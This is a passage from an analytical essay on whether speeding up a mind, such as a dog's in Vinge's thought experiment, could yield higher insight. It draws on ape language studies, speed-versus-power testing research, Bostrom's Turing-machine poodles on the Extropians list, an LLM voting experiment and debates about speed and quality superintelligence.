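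Over the extra months Nim kept learning new signs, but another part of his learning levelled off and he showed no evidence of grammar, as one would expect from Vinge's premise. The lessons ended for practical reasons. Nim was not yet four and had already had 60 temporary volunteer teachers, and the project could not afford enough qualified permanent ones. Terrace adds in a later account that Nim was becoming big enough to injure somebody seriously. A plateau over 19 months of a disrupted childhood is evidence of a limit, but a thousand years is more than 600 times as long.

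Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these projects. In *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language*, Terrace went further than he had in 1979 and argued that chimpanzees cannot even learn words, because they use signs only to demand rewards and never simply to name things. *Sign Language Studies with Chimpanzees in Sanctuary* maintains that signing chimpanzees did acquire vocabulary and phrases, in ways that paralleled children's learning.

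There is also some evidence that apes can understand grammar. *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes* bases its case for Kanzi, a bonobo, on how he responded to sentences that would still make sense with their nouns swapped, so that he had to attend to word order. It also describes a chimpanzee called Sarah, who read the symbols for "Sarah insert apple pail banana dish" and put the apple in the pail and the banana in the dish. Terrace and colleagues had objected that an animal can follow even complicated instructions of this kind by rules that have nothing to do with grammar. If Kanzi did understand word order, he had some grasp of an idea that many people consider purely human. He would still be a long way from conversation, despite decades among people and a board with 395 symbols (*Bo-NO-bouba-kiki*).

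The best record of the effect of time alone comes from three chimpanzees at Georgia State University who had learned to use symbols on a keyboard. Beran and Heimbauer tested them every year from 1999 to 2008 (*A Longitudinal Assessment of Vocabulary Retention in Symbol-Competent Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, 2015). All three kept a vocabulary through the decade, including words for things they rarely saw or asked for. However, their formal lessons had finished, so the tests measured what they remembered, not what they could have learned with more teaching.

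In an earlier test of the same animals, Lana knew about 20 symbols at age 27 and Sherman about 35 at age 25, while Panzee, at 12, knew more than 100 and also understood spoken English. Panzee had lived among people who talked to her since she was a few days old, whereas Lana and Sherman had started later and with more formal training. Three animals are too few to separate the effects of upbringing and individual talent, but the youngest knew the most, so years of experience evidently mattered less than the kind of experience or the chimpanzee's talent. For Vinge's dog, this means the unstated conditions of the thought experiment could matter more than the thousand years.

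### Dog-years and cumulative culture

Dogs have already lived far more than a thousand years between them. Nobody has an exact count of the world's dogs, but there are certainly hundreds of millions. If there are 500 million, they live a thousand years between them roughly every minute. Domestication began some 30,000 to 40,000 years ago, and as far as anyone has noticed, no dog has had what we would call a human insight.

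This would be strong evidence if every dog-year had the same small chance of producing an insight. If that chance were one in a million, the world's dogs would have about 500 insights a year, and somebody would presumably have noticed one, though a dog might have an idea and never show it. But insights may depend on earlier ones, in which case many short lives can't stand in for one long one. A hundred dogs that each live ten years also add up to a thousand dog-years, but each dog starts learning from the beginning. If an insight takes fifty years of preparation, no dog that lives ten years will reach it. In the notation used earlier, the world's dogs are all samples of *R*(dog, 10), so we can't observe *R*(dog, 1,000) by watching them.

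People overcome this problem by passing on what they learn. In what researchers call *cumulative culture*, each generation learns skills and ideas from the one before and improves some of them, until the group has knowledge that no member could have worked out in one lifetime. Researchers often compare this process to a ratchet, which turns forwards but does not slip back. It needs learners who copy well enough to keep an improvement, and somebody who occasionally makes one. Dogs learn from people and other dogs, but they have built up nothing comparable to mathematics or even a set of tools.

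Vinge's dog would not need to pass on what it learned, because it would still be alive to use it. But it would have to remember it for centuries, and animals can store knowledge only in their brains. Humans can also write things down, as Chaser's trainers did when they put each toy's name on it in permanent marker so that they would all use the right one.

Cumulative culture also complicates the comparison with humans. Educated people learned most of what they understand from others, and a human who spent a thousand years alone, without language or books, might miss many human insights too. It would be fairer to compare the lone dog with that person, or to speed up a whole society of dogs. But a lack of culture doesn't fully explain the dog's limits. Pet dogs, Nim and Kanzi all lived among people who already had these insights and in many cases tried hard to teach them. The animals learned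 names, commands and requests, and very little else. Since they did not have to discover anything for themselves, this is better evidence for Vinge's premise than the combined years that dogs have lived.

A thousand years would probably leave an ordinary dog without insights that depend on language or on explicit reasoning about causes. It is much less certain that the dog would gain no human insight at all, because Chaser may already have had a small one. Chaser was still learning when her three years of training ended, and no experiment has tested what a thousand years would add, so we don't know whether a dog that kept its health and its memories would eventually learn something of a different kind.

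## Whether people solve harder problems when given more time

Vinge's question is easier to test on people than on dogs, because researchers can give people a written test and vary the time limit. If Moravec was right that people can solve almost any problem with enough paper, pencils and time, an average thinker should eventually solve whatever a brilliant one solves. But if some problems stay out of an average person's reach however long they work, speed can't make up for every difference between minds, even within one species.

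### Finney's proposal

In October 1997, Nick Bostrom asked the Extropians mailing list whether a human brain, or a dog's, would become superintelligent if somebody sped it up enough. Hal Finney replied that the list had argued about a more conventional version of this question the year before: could a normal person, given enough time, reach the insights of a genius? Finney had said no. However long and hard an average person thought, he argued, that person would not come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics. (Bostrom's own suggestion, that people or even dogs could work through a superintelligent program by hand, did not seem to him to answer the interesting question.)

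Finney had also proposed a test in which an average person would get unlimited time to solve some hard problems from the tests of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. The only difficulty he mentioned was that cheating might be hard to prevent. He did not say what result he expected, though his view of general relativity suggests that he expected most people to get stuck.

We would learn more from people failing to solve an intelligence-test puzzle in unlimited time than from people solving it. The puzzle includes everything needed to solve it, and somebody has checked that it has an answer. Einstein had to work out which facts mattered, without any guarantee that a better theory existed. Someone who can't solve the puzzle in unlimited time therefore has little hope of discovering general relativity, but solving every such puzzle wouldn't show that a person could discover it.

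### Speed tests and power tests

Psychologists have long studied tests similar to Finney's. *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?* defines a *speed test* as one with easy items, but too many for most people to finish in the time allowed, scored by the number completed. A *power test* gives people enough time for every item and counts the correct answers. Most real tests mix the two. Early intelligence tests put little weight on speed. Speed became more important in the 1910s, when testers began to examine people in groups. *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* attributes the change more to efficiency than to any theory of intelligence.

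Finney's test is a power test with no time limit. According to *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off When Dealing With Not Reached*, the psychologist Louis Thurstone defined a person's ability at a kind of task as the level of difficulty at which that person has an even chance of succeeding "in infinite time". This is close to direct reach, *R*(*m*), for a single kind of task. The definition works only if people have limits that time does not remove. If everybody could eventually solve everything, no level of difficulty would lower anyone's chances to one half, and nobody's ability would have a value.

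In practice, testers wait only a limited time. They expect a person's performance to improve as the person slows down, and then to level off. But performance that looks flat over an hour might still be rising slowly, and over a thousand years a slow rise could matter.

### Reasoning tests with and without a time limit

Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices is among the best-known tests of reasoning. Each item is a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing, and the test-taker must work out the pattern's rules and pick the missing figure from eight options. The test's designers meant it to be taken without a time limit, but many researchers set one to save time. Gonthier (2023) compared three versions of the test in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* He randomly divided 295 students at a French university into groups and gave every group the same 18 items, in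 order of difficulty.

| Time limit | Students | Average time used | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 11.9 minutes | 10.5 |
| 20 minutes | 99 | 10.1 minutes | 9.2 |
| 10 minutes | 99 | 8.0 minutes | 8.5 |

Students without a limit solved about two more items than students with ten minutes, a gain of 23 per cent. But even with ten minutes, 84 of the 99 students reached every item. Students given twenty minutes, enough for almost anyone to finish comfortably, also scored lower than those with no limit. When Gonthier compared answers that had taken equally long, the students with a limit were still less accurate. He suggests that they settled for answers they were less sure of, and perhaps took in less of each problem. Some of the gain therefore came from removing the pressure of a clock, so comparing timed and untimed students overstates the effect of extra thinking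 time alone.

Students with no time limit still got seven or eight of the 18 items wrong on average. On the hardest third they answered about 33 per cent correctly, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. This gives Finney only limited support, because the students used little of the time available. The slowest finished in about half an hour. They spent an average of 73 seconds on the seventeenth item and only 45 on the eighteenth, which Gonthier interprets as giving up. They were working for course credit and could not return to earlier items. The experiment measured what people do when nobody hurries them, but Finney wanted to know what they could do if they kept going. A few people in Gonthier's laboratory have stayed for more than an hour to try to solve every item, which is closer to Finney's idea.

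Gonthier found a hint that extra time on hard items brings diminishing returns. The ten-minute limit cut the time students spent on the seventeenth item from 73 seconds to 42, a far larger cut than on the easy items, but accuracy fell no further on hard items than on easy ones. This result covers only about half a minute of extra thought, and extending it to weeks would be rash. Suppose that a student who is stuck has a 1 per cent chance per minute of seeing the rule. Another half-minute would add about half a percentage point to the chance of success, which no experiment of this size would detect, but ten hours would make success almost certain.

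A time limit doesn't seem to change people's rankings much. Gonthier cites earlier studies in which scores on timed and untimed versions of the same test correlated well. His own evidence on this is indirect, since each student took only one version, but the gap between strong and weak students was about as wide without a limit as with one. If the weaker students' main problem had been speed, they should have caught up with unlimited time.

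Without a time limit, students who scored higher tended to take longer per item on average. The correlation was 0.51, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The extra time went mostly on the difficult items. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* also found, among 1,176 young adults, that people with higher intelligence scores took longer over complex decisions. The weaker students in Gonthier's untimed group could have kept working but stopped sooner, either because they had run out of ideas or because they cared less about the answer. Motivation probably played some part, since students who said they enjoyed hard thinking also tended to take longer and score higher. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to pay people well for correct answers and keep them at the problems for days.

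Even a clear result from such a test would concern small differences in ability. Gonthier's participants were all students, whose abilities differ much less than those of an average person and Einstein, and all had human brains. If more time didn't close the gap between students, it would be surprising if it closed the one between dogs and people. But even if it did close the gap between students, Vinge could still be right that a sped-up dog wouldn't reach human insight.

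### Why quick people tend to score higher

Good reasoners take longer over hard problems but are usually quicker at very simple ones. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, pooled 172 studies with 53,542 participants and found that people with higher intelligence scores tend to process information faster. For reaction times, the average correlations run from −0.22, when people press a single button as soon as a signal appears, to −0.40, when they choose among eight buttons. The correlations are negative because shorter times go with higher scores. Squaring them shows that between 5 and 16 per cent of the variation in intelligence scores goes along with variation in reaction time.

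Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, found somewhat stronger correlations among 2,196 people from the west of Scotland, aged about 30, 50 and 69. When people had to choose among four buttons, the correlations ranged from −0.44 in the youngest group to −0.53 in the oldest. But people had ten minutes for the intelligence test's 65 questions, so quick people may have had an advantage simply because they got through more of them.

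Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023), in *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, checked whether time limits could explain the whole correlation between reasoning and speed. They gave 200 people a timed reasoning test and a task in which they pressed a key to match the box where a plus sign appeared, when there were one, two or four boxes. Reasoning scores and reaction times had a correlation of −0.42, which weakened only to −0.32 when the researchers used a statistical model to remove the effect of the time limit. They then split each person's reaction time into a constant part and a part that grew with the number of boxes. The constant part, which reflects the speed of reflexes, was almost unrelated to reasoning (−0.07), but the growing part, which reflects how quickly people decide, had a correlation of −0.48 with it.

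None of this shows that speeding up a mind would make it smarter. Cars with a high top speed also tend to have good brakes, because expensive cars have both, but a more powerful engine doesn't improve the brakes. Similarly, some other feature of the brain, such as control over attention, might make people both quick and clever. In *Faster, Smarter, and More Attentive*, Tsukahara, Mashburn and colleagues (2025) gave 293 people a task that measures how briefly two lines can be shown before a person can no longer tell which is longer. Among single measures of speed, this task is one of the best predictors of intelligence. But differences in how well people controlled their attention statistically accounted for the relation between their performance on the task and their reasoning. Tsukahara and colleagues concluded that better control of attention makes people both faster and smarter.

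This evidence is also correlational, and the answer depends heavily on how researchers measure attention. In *Processing Speed and Executive Attention as Causes of Intelligence*, Mashburn, Barnett and Engle (2023) describe two similar studies that reached opposite conclusions. Attention predicted reasoning and speed did not in a 2002 study, while a 2019 study found that speed predicted intelligence and the measures of attention did not. Mashburn and colleagues favour attention as the more basic cause, but another correlational study is unlikely to settle the question. A better test would be to make people faster and see whether their scores improve.

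### Speeding people up with nicotine

Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, used nicotine, absorbed through the skin, to test whether speeding up people's thinking makes them more intelligent. Each of the 47 participants took the tests both with nicotine and with a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. To measure speed, the researchers timed how quickly people could say whether an item was on a short list they had memorised. They also timed the P3, a brain wave that typically appears about a third of a second or more after a stimulus. Both the answers and the brain wave came sooner with nicotine, but the researchers found no effect on intelligence test scores. They concluded that greater speed does not cause greater intelligence, and that the structure of the brain may explain why the two go together.

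The figures in their conference abstract, *Faster equals smarter?*, are less decisive. If nicotine made no difference to intelligence scores, a difference as large as the one they found would turn up by chance in about 8 experiments out of 100, which just misses the usual threshold of 5 in 100. On the measure of effect size they used, the effect was 0.05 for intelligence and 0.08 for reaction time, and they counted the effect on reaction time as real. The abstract does not give the direction of the difference in intelligence scores, so it could be a small gain or a small loss.

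A gain would have been hard to detect in any case, because nicotine speeds people up so little. *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance* found benefits of between 0.16 and 0.44 standard deviations in the areas where nicotine helped. Der and Deary's 30-year-olds took an average of 539 milliseconds to choose among four buttons, with a standard deviation of 72. Even the largest of these benefits would save them only about 32 milliseconds, a speed-up factor of 1.06. If the correlation of −0.44 between reaction time and intelligence in that group arose entirely because speed raises intelligence, this would raise their average IQ by about three points, which an experiment with 47 people could easily miss.

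Other experiments with nicotine have had conflicting results. In *Smoking and Raven IQ*, participants scored significantly higher on Raven's matrices in a session with smoking than in one without. However, people know whether they have smoked, so their expectations may have affected the result, and regular smokers may do worse when they have to go without. In an experiment that ScienceNordic describes, 24 non-smokers took an attention test with and without nicotine gum. The researcher concluded that they were faster with nicotine but performed worse. Schubert and colleagues' experiment controls better for expectations than the smoking study, but it was small and its result was borderline, so it cannot rule out a modest effect.

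Training can produce much larger gains in speed. *Computerized Cognitive Training with Older Adults* reviewed five studies in which older people practised quick visual tasks for two to twelve weeks. They improved on the main speed test by one to two standard deviations, several times the effect of nicotine, but did no better on a test that required switching between two sequences. They also did no better on a different test of speed, so they may have improved at one kind of task without thinking faster in general.

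Drugs and training also differ from faster hardware in that they speed up only some of the brain's processes. Somebody who thinks faster but forgets at the usual rate can use more of what is in mind before it fades, and Gonthier mentions this as one way speed might help reasoning. An upload on a faster computer would not get this benefit, because its forgetting would speed up by the same factor as its thinking. On a test without a time limit, it would give the same answers as before, only sooner. So even if nicotine had clearly raised people's scores, we could not infer that an upload would reason better at a higher speed.

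The upload would gain time, which is what Finney wanted to give his average person. If it ran 1,000 times faster, an hour-long exam would last nearly six weeks for it. The longest any student in Gonthier's untimed group spent was half an hour.

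## Whether simple steps run fast enough can amount to genius

A student who gets stuck on a puzzle has to find its rule unaided. If somebody instead supplied a complete procedure, in steps so small that none took any cleverness, a simple mind could produce results far beyond its own understanding, and speed would determine only how long it took. In principle, this is the most serious objection to Vinge's dog. Bostrom raised it in the post that led Finney to recall his test with Mensa problems.

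### Twenty poodles and a tape

The objection relies on the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. Turing introduced the idea of computability behind it in a 1936–7 paper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*. The machine has a small number of internal states and a long tape divided into squares, each with one symbol on it. At every step it reads the symbol in front of it and looks up that symbol and its present state in a table, which lists what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Some of these machines are universal, which means they can imitate any other Turing machine if a description of it is written on the tape.

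A universal Turing machine can have a very short table of rules. In 1962 Minsky found one with seven states and four symbols (Neary and Woods, 2011, *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*), so its table has at most 28 rules. If the tape has a repeating pattern on one side of the input, 17 rules are enough.

Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, pointed out that any normal person could work through such a table, given enough scrap paper, time and patience. He also relied on Church's thesis, the widely accepted claim that a Turing machine can carry out any mechanical procedure. If brains work mechanically, and a finite superintelligence does too, then a person with the right program could do whatever the superintelligence does. Bostrom thought that even dogs could manage it, and offered a recipe:

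1. Take twenty poodles.
2. Spend a few months teaching them the basic operations of a Turing machine. Coloured lights provide the input, and the dogs respond by pushing with a paw.
3. Upload the trained dogs to a "Jupiter brain", a hypothetical computer the size of a planet.
4. Present the symbols on a virtual tape to each dog's virtual optic nerve, and read its response from its virtual motor nerves.
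5. Write the instructions on one side of the tape, so that the dogs only have to run back and forth and carry them out.
6. Treat the response that most of the dogs give as the response of the whole group, and give any dog that disagrees a virtual electric shock.
7. Have the machine that the dogs are imitating run an intelligent program. This could be a "universal intelligence algorithm" or a simulation of a human genius's brain.

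The method works in theory. Each dog only has to link a signal to a response, which dogs learn readily, and the tape stores everything else. Because the machine is universal, the same few responses are enough to run any program, however clever. Uploading makes the dogs fast and lets them work for as long as the program takes.

The vote is needed because dogs get bored and make mistakes, though Bostrom assumed they would not all do so at the same moment. If each dog gets one step in a hundred wrong, independently of the others, half or more of the twenty will be wrong together about once in 600 trillion steps. With forty dogs, this would happen about once in 10^29 steps. But if each dog gets one step in ten wrong, a group of twenty fails about once in 140,000 steps, which is far too often for a long program. Independence matters just as much, since a distraction that affected every dog at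 once would defeat the vote. An experimenter might do better to restart each upload from a well-rested copy before it got bored.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built something similar with a small language model in place of the poodles. They used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and language models that attempt such puzzles in one go fail after a few hundred moves at most. Meyerson and colleagues sent the model several separate requests for each move, showing it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. They accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other, and the system finished without an error.

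Another problem was that on some moves the first two answers were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain. Throwing out answers that were badly formatted or unusually long reduced the problem. In theory, the lead an answer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so this kind of checking stays practical even for very long tasks.

The researchers gave the model the strategy because they wanted to test whether it could carry out instructions, separately from whether it could work out what to do. Language models often suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one. The experiment shows that an unreliable worker can complete a very long procedure, which is what Bostrom needed his dogs to do. It doesn't show how to find a procedure that nobody knows yet.

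### Who is clever, the dogs or the program?

The replies to Bostrom's post began within an hour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, objected that the program, not the creature running it, would be superintelligent. He thought it made no difference whether a human, a dog, a robot or a computer ran the program, and that Bostrom had made the same mistake as the philosopher John Searle in his Chinese Room argument.

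Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese messages by following a rule book. The answers are so good that people outside think a Chinese speaker is writing them. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because the person runs one and still understands no Chinese.

Searle's critics answer that understanding could belong to the whole system of person, rules and paper, rather than to the person alone. Searle and Bostrom, whom Yudkowsky compares, both judged the system by its worker, though they drew opposite conclusions. Searle inferred that nothing in the room understood because the worker didn't. Bostrom saw a brilliant performance and gave the dogs credit for it.

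Finney made the same point more gently. He wrote that if fast humans or dogs ran such a program, another entity would come into being, so they could create a superintelligence without being one. Sandberg compared the dogs to neurons, which are not intelligent either. A few days later, list member Hara Ra turned the comparison into a joke. Dogs running between dishes of food would act as nerve impulses, the amount of food in the dishes would set the strength of the connections, and the system would host an uploaded person, perhaps a Tibetan monk.

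We can answer Vinge's question without deciding whether Searle was right. If he was, nobody in the dog house understands anything, and if his critics are right, the program does. Either way, the poodles gain no insight, because pressing a paw when a light turns green doesn't extend what a dog can understand by itself.

Finney's second complaint is a stronger objection to the recipe. Bostrom had assumed that a superintelligent program already existed, and anyone who had one could run it far more efficiently on an ordinary computer than on a pack of dogs. Finney thought the interesting question was how hard the program would be to create. He also wanted to know whether a person sped up a million times would be a superintelligence when using "his own native reasoning powers", which rules out borrowed programs. Vinge's question about the dog has the same restriction, at least implicitly.

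Sandberg answered the original question by distinguishing *qualitative intelligence*, the ability to find good solutions to problems, from *quantitative intelligence*, the ability to solve many problems in a given time. Speeding up a mind raises only the second. His example was an uploaded dog, which "will remain a dog, even if it lives for millennia". In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis made a similar point against Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*. He argued that running faster only saves time, because a machine one-tenth as fast can still do everything the faster one can if somebody is willing to wait ten times as long.

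Sandberg's distinction is less clear when there is a deadline. A faster chess program may have time to look one move further ahead and will then often choose a better move, so its speed improves the solution. Similarly, a researcher who repeats an experiment more often can make fewer errors. Davis's test removes the deadline, and the difference in quality disappears because the slower program eventually finds the same move. Vinge also removed the deadline by giving the dog a thousand years, so Sandberg's distinction holds for his question. But the distinction doesn't prove that the dog would fail, because any insight the dog reached after 900 years would, on this account, have been within its ability from the start.

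Bostrom conceded most of this the next day. He agreed that building the dog house would be useless, that only the whole system would be superintelligent, and that his message had been "rather silly". He said he had posted it to start an interesting discussion.

### An algorithm on the back of an envelope

Bostrom did not give up the idea behind the seventh step of his recipe. He thought a universal intelligence algorithm might be simple enough to write on the back of an envelope, and that a clever person might discover one in a few months or even an afternoon. If nobody had, he thought, it was because such an algorithm would be far too inefficient to be of practical use. He hypothesized that if an arbitrarily powerful computer had cameras, microphones and robot arms, a person of normal intelligence who knew the basics of programming could be taught in less than a week to program it to become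 superintelligent.

He therefore answered yes to Finney's question about the person sped up a million times, provided that the person was well motivated, had learned such an algorithm and could cope with a world that seemed to stand still. This answer again depends on a procedure that somebody else supplies, so it doesn't really meet Finney's condition about native reasoning powers.

Part of the claim is easy to defend, because a simple procedure could in principle find an intelligent program. It would list all possible programs from the shortest upwards, run them side by side, and keep the first one to pass a test of intelligence. But if the shortest intelligent program had only 1,000 bits, about as many as 125 characters of text, there would be around 10^301 candidates of that length. No speed-up mentioned in this debate would make that search practical.

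The procedure also needs the test, which nobody knows how to write. Sandberg raised this problem later in the exchange, when discussing artificial evolution, and wrote that good selection criteria are hard to find because it seems to take an AI to recognise an AI. No human could inspect 10^301 candidates, so the test would have to be automatic, and whoever wrote it would already have to know a great deal about what intelligence is.

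Finney had asked the list a similar question a year earlier. If a genie gave you a computer with infinite speed and memory, how long would it take you to write an intelligent program for it? The few people who replied thought it might take only a few days. Finney was more sceptical, because he found it hard even to say what the first program should be. One could start with Tierra, the biologist Thomas Ray's simulation in which small programs compete and reproduce, and let it run until the programs grew large. He expected the result to be a huge tangle that would take years to study. It might even contain minds as intelligent as ours, talking to each other in fragments of code, without anyone noticing them.

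Bostrom doubted that the genie's computer was logically possible, because it could solve the halting problem. No Turing machine can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The genie's computer is infinitely fast, so you could start any program, wait a second and see whether it had finished. This shows that the device would be more powerful than any Turing machine, but not that it is logically impossible. Finney replied that everybody knew no such computer existed. He had imagined it to separate the difficulty of thinking of a method from the difficulty of running it.

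That separation makes it easier to judge Bostrom's claim. With unlimited speed, some crude methods would probably work, but somebody would still have to choose the method and a way to recognise success. In his first post, Bostrom guessed at a neural network with a few simple architectural features and a simple learning rule, possibly one that combined backpropagation with other methods. Engineers now train large language models with backpropagation, so he was looking in a promising direction. But instead of an afternoon with an envelope, they needed decades of work and a vast amount of human writing.

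### What evolution did without any intelligence

Evolution is the best example of a mindless method that succeeded. In September 1998 Bostrom repeated on the list that no amount of speeding up would give a dog's brain the abilities of a human's. Brent Allsop, another member, disagreed. He wrote that the soup of molecules on the early Earth was less intelligent than any dog, yet it had produced dogs and people, which human designers have never come close to matching. It had done so through "pure random stupidity" on a massive scale over an enormous time. By his reasoning, enough time and numbers might also make up for a dog's lack of intelligence.

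Allsop was right that nothing in the process was intelligent, but wrong to call it purely random. Evolution has variation, selection and inherited memory. Offspring differ from their parents and from one another, some of these differences help them survive and reproduce, and genes carry the successful differences into the next generation, which can build on them.

Selection and memory together can greatly reduce the number of guesses needed to find a working design. Suppose a design consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, and only one combination works. Someone who guesses all 100 again on each attempt will need about 10^30 attempts, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion attempts a second. If each correct choice brought its own benefit, and the guesser could keep it and move on to the next, about 200 attempts would be enough. These conditions are rarely met in nature, since many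 partial designs bring no benefit. But without selection and memory, four billion years would have been far too little time.

A lone dog has weaker versions of all three, since it can try different things, repeat what earned a reward and remember it. Another list member, Damien Sullivan, thought that a universal intelligence algorithm might be no more than doing many things, seeing what happens, picking what worked best and repeating. He added that the difficulty lies in how a mind represents its ideas and chooses among them. He wasn't sure whether these belonged to the algorithm or the hardware, but he thought the dog's hardware would keep it from ever discovering general relativity.

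Evolution changed brains by replacing one generation of thinkers with the next. A sped-up dog's habits may change over a thousand years, but the genes that shaped its brain do not, and it has no descendants in whom a better brain could appear. So evolution is not a counterexample to the claim that speed leaves the thinker unchanged.

Allsop tried to get round this by counting a dog's DNA as part of its intelligence. Since cleverer dogs survive better, he argued, dogs could eventually accomplish everything that people do. That may be true of dogs as a lineage, if cleverness helps them survive and a series of small improvements could turn their brains into something like ours. But Vinge asked about one mind, and this argument is about millions of different dogs over a very long time, the last of which might not be dogs.

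The list had an estimate from the year before of how much computation a sped-up lineage would need. In *Genius Dogs*, Clark (1997) reposted a calculation of Drexler's that he had received second-hand. Drexler had suggested filling a simulated world with simple creatures that must solve problems to get food, and letting them evolve for a few hundred million simulated years. He estimated that simulating every brain that existed before humanity, from the Cambrian explosion 570 million years ago onwards, would take 10^38 machine instructions. A computer the size of a big factory, built with nanotechnology, could perform them in about two years. A supercomputer that performs a billion billion instructions a second would need about three trillion years.

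Finney pointed out that the simulation would also need bodies and an environment, because brains became more intelligent in response to challenges from their surroundings. A frog gains nothing from predicting how flies move unless it has a tongue and there are flies to catch. Going by volume alone, he thought these additions would lengthen the run by four or five orders of magnitude, from two years on the factory-sized computer to between 20,000 and 200,000 years. Bostrom replied that muscles, trees and rivers are much simpler than brains, so a rough approximation might do. But he accepted that with approximations the estimate would no longer be a certain upper limit on the difficulty of creating AI.

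Bostrom was more worried about luck. By his count there are something like 10^18 habitable planets, and we know of intelligent life on only one, though nobody has checked the others. We would find ourselves on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence however rarely that happens, so our existence tells us very little about how often it would happen. In the worst case, if the chance were one in 10^18 per planet, programmers should expect to run the whole simulation about 10^18 times, which would take some 10^56 instructions even by Drexler's low estimate. Allsop appeals to enough time, but the amount needed may be enormous.

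### Is a better mind only a much faster one?

Allsop was replying to a message in a discussion that Bailey (1998) had started the same week with *Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*. Bailey wondered whether a superintelligence would achieve anything that humans could not, or would only achieve the same things sooner. Bostrom answered that if a superintelligence is computable, people could always simulate it step by step, given enough time and resources.

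The AI researcher Katja Grace returned to this argument when she led an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace (2014) noted that people can in principle solve any computable problem by working through the steps of a Turing machine, so a quality superintelligence would seem to be just radically faster than a human at these problems. She asked how it differs from a speed superintelligence.

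Some participants doubted that people could do it even in principle. One, who had imitated a Turing machine for a class, thought that even a massive team would struggle because people make so many bookkeeping errors. Another replied that a worker who gets 5 per cent of steps wrong could use a procedure that tolerates such errors. The voting poodles and the million moves of Meyerson and colleagues support that reply. A person with enough paper and time, and a program to follow, can imitate any computable mind.

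One participant in the reading group mentioned estimates that put the brain's processing power between 10^15 and 10^19 operations a second. Even at the lower figure, someone doing one operation a second with pencil and paper would need about 32 million years to work through one second of another person's thought. Sped up a million times, the same person would still need about 32 years.

The poodles would do even worse. Suppose that simulating a dog takes a thirtieth as much computation as simulating a human, in line with its number of cortical neurons, and that the dogs complete one step per second of their own time. Running twenty dogs would then take more than 600 trillion operations for each step of the program. If the dogs use a very short table of rules, the program also needs more steps. For a program that takes a billion steps on an ordinary Turing machine, Neary and Woods's bounds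 are roughly 10^18 steps on the fastest of the small universal machines and 10^39 on machines like Minsky's, ignoring constant factors. Researchers had long suspected that the smallest machines were even slower.

These figures describe the better mind as faster by some huge factor, but they don't support Grace's suggestion, because the factor varies between tasks. If the mind were only faster, the factor would be the same for all of them. A machine would need an enormous advantage in speed to match Shannon's chess master by exhaustive search, yet it would easily beat the master at arithmetic. So no single speed-up factor can account for the difference between a mind that searches blindly and one that knows where to look. One participant in the reading group made the related point that, under steady improvement, the time a system needs for each task shrinks smoothly as it gets faster, but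 can drop suddenly for some tasks as its methods get better.

Bostrom had reached a similar view in 1998. Although people could in principle do whatever a superintelligence does, he thought calling it qualitatively superior might be the least misleading description in practice. It would have more processing power and would use it to find better concepts and rules of thumb.

The larger difficulty with Grace's suggestion is that the person needs a program. A participant imagined a Dark Lord who gives a monkey an extremely fast universal computer. The monkey wants unlimited bananas but has no idea how to use the computer to get them. Another participant distinguished between an agent that could do any intellectual task if it followed the right procedure and an agent that can work out which procedure to follow. Speed helps the first kind of agent in exactly the way Bostrom described, but it helps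 the second only as far as that agent's own way of searching allows.

Hardly anybody believes that dogs and people differ only in speed. But that would follow if the ability to imitate any computable mind step by step made people equal to every such mind except in speed, because poodles could be trained to carry out the same steps. The two cases are not quite alike, though, because people invented the Turing machine and can write programs for it, whereas the poodles need somebody to train them, prepare the tape and choose the program. A person who imitated a genius by hand could also read the answers at the end and perhaps learn something from them, while a poodle would not know that there had been a question.

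## Whether humans stand to greater minds as dogs stand to humans

Even if a thousand years would leave a dog without human insight, we can't yet conclude anything about a sped-up human. To apply the dog example to humans, Vinge needed the third step of his argument, that some possible minds stand to humans as humans stand to dogs. Later writers repeated this comparison more often than they defended it, and most of them changed it.

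The comparison is ambiguous, because dogs fall short of us in two ways. A dog wouldn't discover that the Earth goes round the Sun, and wouldn't understand it if we explained it. Most people wouldn't have discovered it either, but they understand it once somebody explains it. The direct reach *R*(*m*) covers only what a mind can find by its own thinking. Let *F*(*m*) be everything the mind could understand with a patient teacher. *F*(*m*) contains all of *R*(*m*), and for people it is probably much larger. Vinge's argument requires only that a greater mind have insights outside *R*(human). In some later versions, the greater mind has insights outside *F*(human), which is a much stronger claim.

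### From Vinge's dog to Urban's chimpanzee

In the *FAQ* of August 1998, Bostrom turned Vinge's question into the safer statement that no sped-up dog brain would equal a human one. He was more careful about humans, writing that "some people think" there could be a strong superintelligence that no human brain could match at any speed, and warning that the distinction between weak and strong superintelligence might not be clear-cut. Only the word "similarly" connects this reported opinion to his statement about dogs.

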